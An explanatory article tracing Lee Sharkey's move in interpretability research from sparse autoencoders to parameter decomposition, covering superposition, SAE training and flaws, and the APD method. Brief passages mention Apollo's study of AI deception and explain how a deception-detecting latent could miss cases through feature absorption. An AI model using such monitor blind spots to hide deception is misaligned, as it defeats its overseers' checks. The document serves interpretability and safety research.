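# Lee Sharkey's shift from sparse autoencoders to parameter decomposition

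## Features, superposition and the 2022 sparse autoencoder report

Lee Sharkey is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. In December 2022, at the AI safety company Conjecture, he led a short report on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a technique that soon became one of the field's standard tools. He then co-founded Apollo Research and supervised further work on SAEs. He later came to think that SAEs describe what passes through a network but not the computation itself. From January 2025, he and his colleagues, first at Apollo and then at the company Goodfire, published a series of methods that instead take apart the network's weights, an approach they call parameter decomposition.

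Sharkey's shift depends on the distinction between a network's parameters and its activations. Training sets the parameters, or weights, which determine what the network computes and stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the network produces internally while it processes a particular input. In a typical layer, the network multiplies a list of activations by a matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function to each result, and passes the new list to the next layer. Sparse autoencoders are used to analyse only the activations.

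### Neurons and superposition

Each number that comes out of the non-linear function is a neuron. Some neurons in image networks, such as those that respond to curves, each stand for one property of the input. Researchers call such a property a feature, though they haven't agreed on a definition. Neurons that stand for a single feature seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this, which researchers call polysemantic, make it hard to explain a network one neuron at a time.

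*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), by a group mostly at Anthropic, proposed superposition as a cause. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network stores more than n features by giving each its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. This works because most features are absent from most inputs, so features with overlapping directions seldom occur together.

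*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates superposition with three colours stored as vectors in a plane. Red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), so the vectors are 120 degrees apart. The readout for each colour is the dot product of the stored vector with that colour's vector, with any negative result replaced by zero, an operation called ReLU. Pure red gives dot products of 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others, so the readout after ReLU is exactly right. Red and green together at full strength give 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The readout identifies the correct pair but halves both strengths, a kind of distortion called interference. All three colours at full strength add up to the zero vector, which also represents black, so the scheme fails when all three are present at once. With at most two colours present,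 each stored vector corresponds to exactly one mixture.

The same holds on a larger scale. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that a readout of this form identifies the active features with high probability when the expected number of active features is at most on the order of d/log n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of features. The proof assumes that features are either on or off and that their directions are well spread out. If the readout has to work for every possible combination of active features, the guarantee covers only up to about √d active features at a time.

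Elhage and colleagues tested whether very small networks would learn such a scheme by themselves. They trained the networks to compress 20 artificial features into 5 numbers and then reconstruct the features. A linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at its output did the same when the features were usually present. As the features became rarer, it began to store more than five, at first by placing pairs of features in opposite directions.

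If large networks do this too, the usual tools for finding structure in data cannot undo it. Principal component analysis, the best known of them, finds the perpendicular axes along which the data vary most, so it can return at most n axes in n dimensions. Applied to the three colours, it would return two perpendicular axes, at most one of which could line up with a colour. Recovering all three requires a method that can return more directions than there are dimensions, called an overcomplete set.

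### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bruno Olshausen and David Field had already developed such a method, sparse coding, in the 1990s in their work on vision. Given many data vectors, sparse coding finds a large "dictionary" of directions such that each vector is a sum of only a few of them. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) applied the idea to word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language software. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) showed that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its separate meanings (the garment, the drawn match), and that sparse coding can approximately recover those vectors.

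The nearest precedent on a modern language model was *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), in which Yun, Chen and colleagues learned one dictionary for all twelve layers of BERT. One direction in the dictionary responded to the word "left" in the sense of departing. Using only the strength of that direction to separate the verb from other uses of "left" was about as accurate as using a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech.

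In this earlier work, finding the few active directions for each data vector meant solving a separate small optimisation problem. A sparse autoencoder replaces that search with a single pass through a small network. It takes an activation vector x of h numbers and processes it in two steps.

The encoder multiplies x by a learned matrix, adds a learned bias, and applies a ReLU:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$$

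The result c is a list of J nonnegative coefficients, where J is usually larger than h. The decoder reconstructs x as Dc, a weighted sum of learned directions with these coefficients as the weights. The directions are the columns of the matrix D, called the dictionary. Each column is one latent, which may or may not match a feature that the network uses.

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to make the following loss small:

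$$L = \frac{1}{h}\lVert x - Dc\rVert^2 + \frac{\alpha}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}|c_j|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total size of the coefficients and pushes most of them to exactly zero. The number α sets the penalty's weight. Every column of D must have length one. Otherwise, the autoencoder could shrink its coefficients and lengthen those columns to compensate, which would make the penalty tiny without making the coefficients any sparser.

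This loss does not measure whether the dictionary matches the true features, so an autoencoder could reconstruct its data well, with few active latents, using a dictionary of the wrong directions. Testing whether this happens requires data whose true features are known.

### The Conjecture experiment

Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge ran that test in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which they labelled an interim report and published quickly so that others could build on it.

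Sharkey and his coauthors made artificial activations with 256 dimensions. They drew 512 random directions, twice the number of dimensions, to serve as the true features. Each data point was a sum of a few of these, five on average, each multiplied by a random strength between 0 and 1. To make the data more like a real network's, they made some features occur much more often than others and correlated the features' probabilities of occurring. Then they trained autoencoders on the sums alone.

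To score the result they used the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree: it is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. For each true feature F<sub>g</sub> the score takes the most similar latent D<sub>j</sub> in the dictionary, and it then averages over all G true features:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\max_{j}\ \mathrm{CosineSim}(D_j, F_g)$$

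Taking the maximum is necessary because the autoencoder may learn the features in any order. But it also means the score doesn't penalize duplicates and junk in a dictionary that contains every true feature. The Conjecture report partly acknowledged this weakness.

The autoencoders recovered the true features, to the authors' "slight surprise". With a dictionary of the right size, recovery was good for penalties α from about 0.03 to 0.3. Below that range, the autoencoder could reconstruct its data well while finding the wrong directions, so a low reconstruction error did not show that it had recovered the true features. Recovery was nearly complete for dictionaries from one to eight times the true size, and the score fell only slowly beyond that. Larger dictionaries needed larger penalties, at least partly because the loss formula divides by J, which weakens the penalty at a given α as the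 dictionary grows.

Others soon confirmed the toy result. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* replicated it in June 2023, with public code, and also mentions replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai.

The team had no list of a real network's true features to compare with, so they needed other signs that a dictionary was the right size. One was dead latents, which never activate. In the toy data, these almost never occurred unless the dictionary had more latents than there were true features or the penalty was too high. Another sign was a flat stretch in the losses as α rose. The last was similarity between dictionaries of different sizes, which should be high if both have found the true features and will probably be low if both are wrong.

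### Weak results on a language model

The team then studied a language model of their own, a six-layer transformer (the standard architecture for such models) with 31 million parameters. Each layer passed a vector of 256 numbers, the model's width, to the next. The team trained autoencoders on the 1,024 neurons inside a layer's MLP, the block that does most of the layer's non-linear computation.

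All the signs looked different from those in the toy data. Dictionaries of different sizes matched poorly, with an MMCS that never rose above about 0.4. Even the largest dictionary, with 102,400 latents, had no dead ones. If the toy results carried over, this would mean that the model had more than 100,000 features, or 400 for every dimension of its width. The Conjecture report included a warning to take this with "a very heavy pinch of salt", and Sharkey later regretted giving a number at all, since many people read too much into it.

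There were several other possible explanations. The autoencoders might have been too small or trained too briefly. Real activations might contain noise, or far more superposition than the toy data, which had only two features per dimension. The report also raised the possibility that a language model has no consistent true features to find, and that a range of directions might represent a feature better than a single direction.

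In a brief update on 30 April 2023, the team said they now suspected that the autoencoders in the first report had been severely undertrained. They had trained a very small language model, of width 16, and fitted autoencoders to the 64 neurons of one of its layers. The new plots looked much more like those from the toy data. The team estimated, "very, very tentatively", that the layer held between 512 and 1,024 features, and they could easily label roughly 600 of them. One latent, for example, responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". If the earlier autoencoders were undertrained, the absence of dead latents was poor evidence about the number of features, and little remained to support the figure of 100,000. The new estimate was 8 to 16 features per neuron, while the old one implied at least 100, but the two models differ too much for a strict comparison.

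### The early doubt about cost

Before the update, the large figure had led the team to question the whole approach. They had stored about 15 million activation vectors for a single layer of a small model and trained autoencoders many times larger than the MLP they were studying. They warned in the Conjecture report that if the number of features per dimension stayed that high or grew, applying the method to the largest models would be "possibly more costly than training the models themselves". Using it to inspect a model repeatedly during training, which the team considered important for safety, would be even less practical.

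They therefore wrote that an alternative from Elhage and colleagues, building models without superposition, was looking "increasingly attractive". Sharkey's first published doubt about sparse autoencoders thus appeared in his first report on them. That doubt was about expense. Apart from the remark about consistent features, the report did not question whether the latents were the right things to look for.

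Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic also tried to prevent superposition during training. They forced neurons to activate rarely, in some models so strictly that only one could be active at a time. This removes superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The researchers explained why with an example that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, each indicating a different next word. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model predicts that feature's word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture would not produce language models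 whose neurons each have one meaning, and they gave up this approach. The remaining option was to decompose ordinary models after training.

### The two papers of 2023

Sharkey, by then at Apollo Research, supervised the first large follow-up. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small public language models. To measure how interpretable a latent was, they showed GPT-4 passages on which it was active and asked for a description. A second model used the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. In the early layers, the latents scored well above individual neurons, principal components and other baselines on average. This advantage shrank in later layers and had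 nearly disappeared by the last one.

The paper also gave a first indication of how much compute the method needed, reporting that one training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. But the dictionaries were small and lost information. When the team replaced the activations of one layer of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

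Bricken and colleagues published their results a few weeks later, in October 2023. They studied a model with only one layer and 512 neurons, but trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, about five hundred times as many as Conjecture had collected. They mostly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One team member scored a sample of latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable and 0 meant he could not even form a guess. They preferred the sparse autoencoder to stronger sparse coding algorithms partly because it scales to this much data. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the network itself cannot access from its activations.

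These two papers made the method popular, and later work usually cites them together with the Conjecture report. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), for example, cites all three for the usual practice of training one autoencoder on the activations of one layer. Neither of the two papers established what a full dictionary for a very large model would cost, because both used models that were tiny even by 2023 standards.

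In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues reported that sparsity and accuracy traded off smoothly as they varied the penalty α, with no bend in the curve to mark one dictionary as the right one. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse directions, but said that many more experiments were needed. The toy data of December 2022 did have a correct decomposition, because Sharkey and his colleagues had built one into it.

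## What Sharkey came to doubt about sparse autoencoders

Sharkey reviewed the Conjecture report himself about a year after it appeared. He had posted the report on the forum LessWrong, whose users review posts from an earlier year each winter and vote on the most important ones. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* lists him among the first prizewinners for reviews, and reviewing closed on 14 January 2024, so he probably wrote his in December 2023 or early January 2024.

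The review, which appears below Conjecture's report on LessWrong, was mostly favourable. Sharkey expected SAEs to remain "a pretty central method" for the foreseeable future, and he guessed that the report had sped up Anthropic's work on superposition by 0.1 to 4 months. He regretted the figure of 100,000 features, and he called dividing the penalty by the size of the dictionary "pretty silly".

He then said that SAEs did not summarise how features interact, dealt poorly with attention (the part of a transformer that moves information between words), and used a penalty that made the coefficients too small. His most basic complaint was that SAEs find directions that can be separated in the activations, which are probably not the features that matter most to the network's function. He also thought the latents were probably too fine-grained. He had doubted in 2022 whether anyone could afford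 to use the method on large models, and he now also doubted whether it found the right features, though he and his collaborators were still trying to fix it.

The fault in the penalty is the easiest to demonstrate. Arthur Conmy, another interpretability researcher, replied to the review with an example that also appears in *All of Lee Sharkey's Comments + Replies*. Suppose an autoencoder has a single latent and has to reconstruct the number 2. If its output is x, its loss is the squared error plus the size of x:

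$$(x-2)^2 + x$$

The derivative, 2(x − 2) + 1, is zero at x = 1.5, so the loss is lowest there instead of at the correct answer, 2. More generally, for a true value a and a penalty weight λ, the best output is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. The penalty therefore reduces the larger coefficients by the same amount and sets the weakest to zero. Researchers call this shrinkage, and they soon found ways around it. One is to keep only the k largest coefficients for each input and set the rest to zero, which makes a penalty on their size unnecessary.

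### Apollo Research and the Sparsify agenda

Sharkey was by then at Apollo Research, a London organisation set up to study deception by AI models. In its founding announcement of 29 May 2023, Apollo described a programme split between interpretability and testing models' behaviour, with superposition as the first interpretability problem (Apollo Research, 2023). In a job advertisement that August, Apollo named Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun as the leaders of the interpretability work, with guidance from Sharkey. Bushnaq, Braun and Stefan Heimersheim were later joint first authors of the first paper on parameter decomposition.

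On 3 April 2024, Sharkey published *Sparsify*, a research agenda for the next two years or more. SAEs were one of its core methods. He wrote that he brought them up so often that it had become "a point of personal embarrassment".

The plan's first step was to improve SAEs, especially on attention. The next was to "decompile" a network by building a version of it that computes directly with sparse latents. SAEs would find the latents in each layer, and transcoders would learn how the latents of one layer produce those of the next. Another SAE, trained on the transcoders' latents, might then find groups that work together across layers. Finally, an automated procedure would describe these parts in words, passing forwards and backwards through the network to refine each description.

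Sharkey based the plan on the idea that a good description of a network is both accurate and short. Reconstruction error measures accuracy, and few active latents keep the description of any one input short. He acknowledged that he had no formal reason to expect sparse latents to be easy to put into words, although the assumption seemed to work. He said he would support research into it but did not plan to do it himself.

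Two readers challenged this reasoning in the comments. One of them, Erik Jenner, pointed out that a large enough dictionary could have a separate latent for every input. Only one latent would then be active at a time, which is as sparse as possible but explains nothing. Sharkey answered that such a description would grow with the size of the dataset, so a short description has to reuse its parts on many inputs. This is a good answer if the goal is a short description, but an SAE's loss rewards the sparsity Jenner criticised and has no penalty for extra latents.

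The other reader, Ryan Greenblatt, doubted that SAEs worked well enough to build on. He said he would bet against mild changes to SAEs yielding short, understandable explanations good enough that a model run on them would perform as well as one trained with more than 75% of the original compute. Sharkey replied that he was "not totally convinced" that SAEs were the final solution, but that they were the best tool available and that science often advances with imperfect tools.

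### End-to-end sparse autoencoders

*Sparsify* relied on a new kind of SAE to find the features that affect the network's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), including Sharkey, described it in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. An ordinary SAE learns to copy the activations of one layer, so it has to use latents for any pattern that makes up much of those activations, even if later layers don't use it. The end-to-end version is trained to preserve the network's output instead. The researchers replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network. The loss was the difference between the resulting next-word probabilities and the original ones, plus the usual sparsity penalty.

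On GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the end-to-end SAEs needed fewer than half as many active latents per input as ordinary SAEs to preserve the model's performance equally well, and their latents were about as easy to interpret. This supported the complaint in Sharkey's review, since it suggested that many of the latents an ordinary SAE activates describe the data but contribute little to the model's output.

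But with the new loss, a reconstruction can lead to the right output through different computations in the later layers, in which case its latents don't describe what the original network does. The team therefore trained a second version that also had to reproduce the activations of the later layers. This brought the computation closer to the original but required somewhat more active latents. Both versions still split up activations, one layer at a time.

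In an undated comment, written between the *Sparsify* discussion and January 2025, Sharkey asked how one might directly train a meta-SAE, an SAE that breaks down the latents of another SAE. He added that Apollo was working on something he thought would do this, though so far only in toy models. That work was probably the first parameter decomposition method, which the team published in January 2025.

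### Features as single directions

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, makes the fullest case against SAEs. It surveys the whole field and lists many faults in sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs and transcoders. Its authors included researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind who had built such dictionaries themselves, so the list is more than Sharkey's personal complaint. However, his coauthors could agree that the method has open problems without wanting to replace it.

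One fault was that SAEs still reconstructed activations poorly. OpenAI had trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the model's activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. This is far below the 75% in Greenblatt's bet, which also required explanations that people can understand. Prediction error increased less than this figure suggests, because language models improve slowly as compute grows. But even an SAE this large missed much of what separates GPT-4 from a considerably weaker model.

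A larger dictionary might reduce that error, but it would not help if some features are not single directions, because an SAE assumes that every feature is one. Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. They also found evidence that models use the circle to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

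With seven days spaced evenly around a circle, about 51 degrees apart, moving two days ahead is a turn of about 103 degrees from any starting day, so the network can do the whole calculation with a single rotation. An SAE could reconstruct the same activations perfectly with seven latents, one for each day. It could also use four, for the positive and negative halves of two axes, but most days would then need two active latents, so the sparsity penalty favours using seven. Each of the seven is easy to label, but none represents the circle, and the labels don't show that the latents belong together.

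Sharkey and colleagues distinguished the weak claim that networks represent some features as directions from the strong claim that they represent all features this way. The weak claim has good support and is enough to explain why so many latents make sense. But an SAE can account for everything in the activations only if something close to the strong claim is true. The days of the week are a counterexample to the strong claim, though they don't show how common such features are.

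### Sparsity as a guide to interpretability

Using SAEs also means assuming that the sparsest description is the easiest to understand. *Open Problems* illustrates two effects that count against this. In feature splitting, a small dictionary has one latent for cats, and a larger dictionary instead has separate latents for different breeds. In feature absorption, a latent seems to respond to words that begin with "e" but does not activate on "elephant", because a more specific latent for elephants activates instead.

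The penalty itself can produce both effects. Suppose a network represents "begins with e" and "elephant" as two perpendicular directions of length one, and the word "elephant" activates both at strength 1. An SAE with one latent for each direction can reconstruct this perfectly with two coefficients of 1, for a total penalty of 2. An SAE with a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions can also reconstruct it perfectly, with one coefficient of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The "begins with e" latent is then no longer needed for "elephant". The same arithmetic favours one latent for "Siamese cat" over separate latents for "cat" and "Siamese", provided the dictionary has room for every breed.

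Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector. The latent's label looks right on nearly every example but fails on a few exceptions that can't be predicted from the label. For example, someone monitoring a deception latent could miss a particular kind of deception that has its own latent.

Sharkey and colleagues say researchers debate whether splitting is a defect. A Siamese is a cat, so the broad and narrow latents could both be correct, and a larger dictionary may show the same structure in finer detail. Bricken and colleagues took roughly this view when they observed splitting in 2023. But the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. If the latents change with that choice and no size is special, they can't all be the network's own basic units.

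The latents of large dictionaries also seem to be divisible. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a meta-SAE on the directions in an SAE's dictionary. It broke a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also found that small dictionaries miss some information that larger ones capture. These findings are a problem for anyone who wants a unique list of features, but much less so for someone who only needs latents that are useful for a given task.

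### Latents as units of computation

Even a latent with an accurate label may play no part in the network's computation. An ordinary SAE is trained only on activations, and these reflect the structure of the text as well as what the network does with it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) describes SAEs trained on the activations of untrained transformers with random weights. Their latents scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as those from trained networks. A high score therefore can't show that a network learned to use the latents, though the latents of trained networks may still be meaningful.

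Related latents also tend to point in similar directions, which is another sign of missing structure. In Filan's June 2025 interview, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey gave the example of latents for Einstein, Munich and lederhosen. Superposition alone does not explain why these are close together, since overlapping directions interfere. Jake Mendel, a colleague at Apollo, had made this point in 2024.

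Sharkey's explanation was that the network has to process all three features in some way specific to German things. If later weights apply the same transformation to anything German, a shared direction lets those weights act on all three. Features for animals would be close together for the same reason, and those for furry animals closer still. On this view, the network's computation determines how the features are arranged, and a list of features leaves that computation out.

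He presented this as a hypothesis, and no experiment had yet tested it. He also admitted to Filan that splitting a network into computations might "kick the can down the road", because the computations could have an unexplained geometry too. His objection to sparse autoencoders is strongest against the idea that latents are a network's most basic units. The meta-SAE's division of the Einstein latent into parts that include Germany supports this objection, but it shows only that latents share structure, not that later computation is the cause.

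### One layer at a time

A standard SAE analyses the activations at one place in the network, but a computation may be spread over several layers or attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention). If the SAEs in three successive layers each find a latent for the same topic, the method does not show whether the network has one feature or three. Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers, address part of this problem. Other variants address other parts, but they use different ideas of what a feature is.

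Attention seems to have been especially important in changing Sharkey's mind. He had worked on it with several junior researchers, and told Filan that one could make progress by adding an SAE in one place and a transcoder in another, but that this wasn't conceptually satisfying. He wanted a method that would apply to any architecture without modification, which was one of his stated reasons for decomposing parameters.

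### The crisis of 2025

Sharkey soon presented these problems as a crisis for the whole field. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025), published after he had left Apollo for Goodfire, is a version of a talk he gave at Google DeepMind earlier that year. He borrowed the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which researchers share a set of ideas and methods, called a paradigm, until the results it can't explain pile up and force a change. Sharkey argued that mechanistic interpretability, which many people describe as too young to have a paradigm, had inherited one from computational neuroscience, including the idea that networks represent things in patterns spread over many neurons.

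He saw two waves within that paradigm. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers looked for meaning in individual neurons, until polysemantic neurons became too big a problem to ignore. The second began in 2022 with the work on superposition and SAEs. Its unsolved problems were largely those in *Open Problems*, and Sharkey thought many of them came from the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature. He concluded from splitting and absorption that sparsity was not really the right thing to optimise, though he had defended it against Jenner a little over a year earlier.

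Sharkey called a set of experiments at Google DeepMind "the straw that broke the camel's back". In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help with a practical problem, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They compared classifiers that read a few SAE latents with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. The important test used kinds of requests absent from the training data, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

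The linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new kinds of requests. A classifier using a single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. With around 20 latents, it fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the new requests. The team had hoped the SAE-based classifiers would do better there, since a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts might rely less on accidental patterns. They decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

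Some researchers thought this was too harsh on SAEs. In their view, the experiment mainly tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If that idea is wrong, a perfect dictionary would have failed too. They also pointed to a task where SAEs offer something that ordinary probes do not. If a classifier relies on a known but irrelevant cue, such as a person's gender, researchers can find and remove the latents for that cue, even without labelled data that isolates it. The DeepMind results are strong evidence against using SAEs to detect harmful requests, but weaker evidence about whether latents match the network's computation, which was Sharkey's main concern.

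Dictionary methods also continued to produce results. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* praised work Anthropic published in March 2025. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoders whose latents can contribute to several later layers, and traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered particular prompts. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated latents for Texas, then latents for saying "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, so these latents did affect the output, at least in the cases studied. Sharkey acknowledged that this progress was real, that not everyone felt there was a crisis, and that his account was subjective.

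The 2026 proofs by Ivanitskiy and colleagues assume that each feature has its own direction, so they do not settle how to treat cases like the days of the week. The dispute over splitting also remained open, and in May 2026 Sharkey and his colleagues published a direct measurement of splitting in a language model.

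## Mechanisms in place of features: the first two parameter decomposition methods

Sharkey and his colleagues already had an alternative to SAEs when they published *Open Problems*, with its long list of the method's problems. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. Sharkey's LessWrong profile dates that paper to 25 January 2025, four days before *Open Problems*. Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq and Stefan Heimersheim worked on both.

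Sharkey told Filan that APD grew out of his own dissatisfaction with SAEs and Bushnaq's search for a theoretical basis for taking networks apart. Sharkey had the idea of splitting the parameters into sparsely used directions and suggested the first versions of the training losses. Bushnaq developed much of the theory, and Dan Braun ran most of the experiments, many of them with Heimersheim. Heimersheim and Jake Mendel looked for flaws in the basic idea.

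### Parameter components

If one writes out all of a network's weight matrices as a single list of N numbers, the network becomes one vector, θ*, in a space with N dimensions. A parameter component is another vector in that space, with an entry for every weight in the network. Braun and colleagues look for a set of components P<sub>1</sub>, …, P<sub>C</sub> that meets three demands:

- **Faithfulness:** the components sum to the original network's parameters.
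- **Minimality:** on any given input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- **Simplicity:** each component uses as little computational machinery as possible, measured by the total rank of its matrices.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, reads one direction of its input and writes to one direction of its output.

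Each demand rules out decompositions that the other two allow. A single component equal to the whole network is faithful and minimal but not simple. A neuron-by-neuron description is faithful and fairly simple but not minimal, because neurons are polysemantic and a typical input needs many of them. Without faithfulness, the components could come from a different network that gives the same outputs.

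Minimality makes sense only if a network uses few of its mechanisms at a time. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact "the sky is blue" in weights scattered over several layers. Those weights form a single vector in parameter space, and removing it should change the output only on text that relies on the fact.

The other premise is that the shortest description is the best. For an input x, the length of the description in bits is roughly

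$$L(x) = \sum_{\text{active } c} \big(\log_2 C + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{rank}(P_c)\big)$$

Here log<sub>2</sub> C is the number of bits needed to identify an active component, and α is the number of bits added by each unit of rank. With 1,024 components and α = 8, two rank-one components active together take 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits, while a single rank-two component that merges them takes 10 + 16 = 26. But when only one of the two is needed, the merged component still takes 26 bits, whereas the rank-one component takes 18. Merging therefore shortens the description if both are active on more than 4/9 of the inputs that use either.

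This lets the theory handle multidimensional features, such as the circle of weekdays, because pieces that the network nearly always uses together become one component. However, the threshold for merging depends on α. At α = 0, everything merges back into the original network, and as α approaches infinity, every component becomes rank one. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that α controls the resolution of the decomposition. Researchers who use SAEs face a similar choice when they set the dictionary size.

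### Features defined by mechanisms

Braun and colleagues use "mechanisms" to mean the network components that meet the three demands, and they define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. For example, a network has a cat feature if it has a component that it uses when the input contains a cat. A property can be a feature even if people don't understand it. Under this definition, "cat" is also a better candidate than "cat or car", because a component that detects both cats and cars needs the machinery for both and is active more often.

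In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey concluded that mechanisms, not features, are the fundamental units of neural networks. On this view, representations result from computations, and some mechanisms may not correspond to any feature in the usual sense. For example, if a layer rotates every activation vector in the same way, the rotation is a step in the network's algorithm, but no particular property of the input triggers it.

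The new definition was also supposed to prevent feature splitting. Consider a layer that copies a two-dimensional vector, and suppose the vector stores red, green and blue as in the earlier example of superposition. A transcoder can imitate this layer with one latent per colour, or with one for every shade. But the layer's weights cannot be split into three components that are each used for only one colour. The green component would have to output zero for red and blue. Every vector in the plane is a combination of the red and blue directions, so a linear map that gives zero for both also gives zero for green. The layer therefore remains a two-dimensional mechanism. This argument is exact only for the layer's own output, because later non-linear steps can hide errors.

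### How APD trains its components

Testing every combination of components by removing them would take far too long, since even 20 components have more than a million combinations. APD instead estimates each component's importance from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the weights. The components start out random, and each training step has four passes through the network:

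1. The first forward pass runs an input through the network and records the output.
2. The first backward pass calculates the gradient of each output number with respect to every weight. Multiplying the gradient by a component's entries and adding up the results gives an estimate of how much that output would change without the component.
3. The second forward pass uses only the k components with the highest scores, added together.
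4. The second backward pass adjusts those components so that their output comes closer to the original network's.

The score in the second step is called an attribution. For a network with d output numbers f<sub>o</sub>, it is

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x)\cdot P_c\big)^2}$$

Training also reduces two other losses. One is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. The other is a stand-in for rank, since rank changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. APD penalises the singular values of each active component's matrices. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions, and the matrix's rank falls by one each time one of them is driven to zero.

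Gradients can misrepresent importance. Filan gave the example of a car whose driver isn't braking. Removing the brakes would change nothing at that moment, but pressing them slightly would slow the car, so a measure based on small changes counts them as in use. The opposite error can occur in attention, where a small change to the weights may have almost no effect even though removing them would have a large one. Sharkey said he was not committed to gradient attributions and wanted to replace them.

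Braun and colleagues also described a way to satisfy faithfulness and minimality without finding any real mechanisms. One could take a set of specialist networks, each able to do one of the original network's tasks but otherwise unrelated to that network, subtract their sum from the original weights, and give each specialist an equal share of the difference. The adjusted specialists would sum to the original network, and each input would need only one of them.

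To exclude such cases, they defined inactivity more strictly. Components count as inactive only if removing any combination of them, partly or completely, does not change the output. APD did not train on this condition directly because checking it in full would have taken too much computation.

### The first toy results

The first test was the toy model from Elhage and colleagues, which compresses features into fewer numbers with a matrix W and reconstructs them with the same matrix turned on its side, followed by a ReLU. For the three colours, the matrix is

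$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

Each column of W is one colour's direction. (In his interview with Filan, Sharkey instead described the matrix as having one row per feature.) The natural mechanisms are three matrices that each keep one column of W and have zeros elsewhere. They sum to W, and each has rank one.

They also pass the minimality test. For pure red, the red matrix alone gives 1, 0 and 0, the same as the full network's output after the ReLU. For red and green together, the red and green matrices give 1/2, 1/2 and 0, as the full network does. Standard ways of factoring a matrix would return at most two pieces, as would principal component analysis.

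Braun and colleagues tested networks that stored 5 features in 2 dimensions and 40 features in 10. APD recovered the directions of the columns almost perfectly, scoring 0.998 and 0.996 on the MMCS measure from the Conjecture report. But the recovered columns were too short, averaging 89% and 94% of their true length. This resembles the shrinkage in SAEs, and the researchers suspected it came from a conflict between the rank penalty and the need to reproduce the output.

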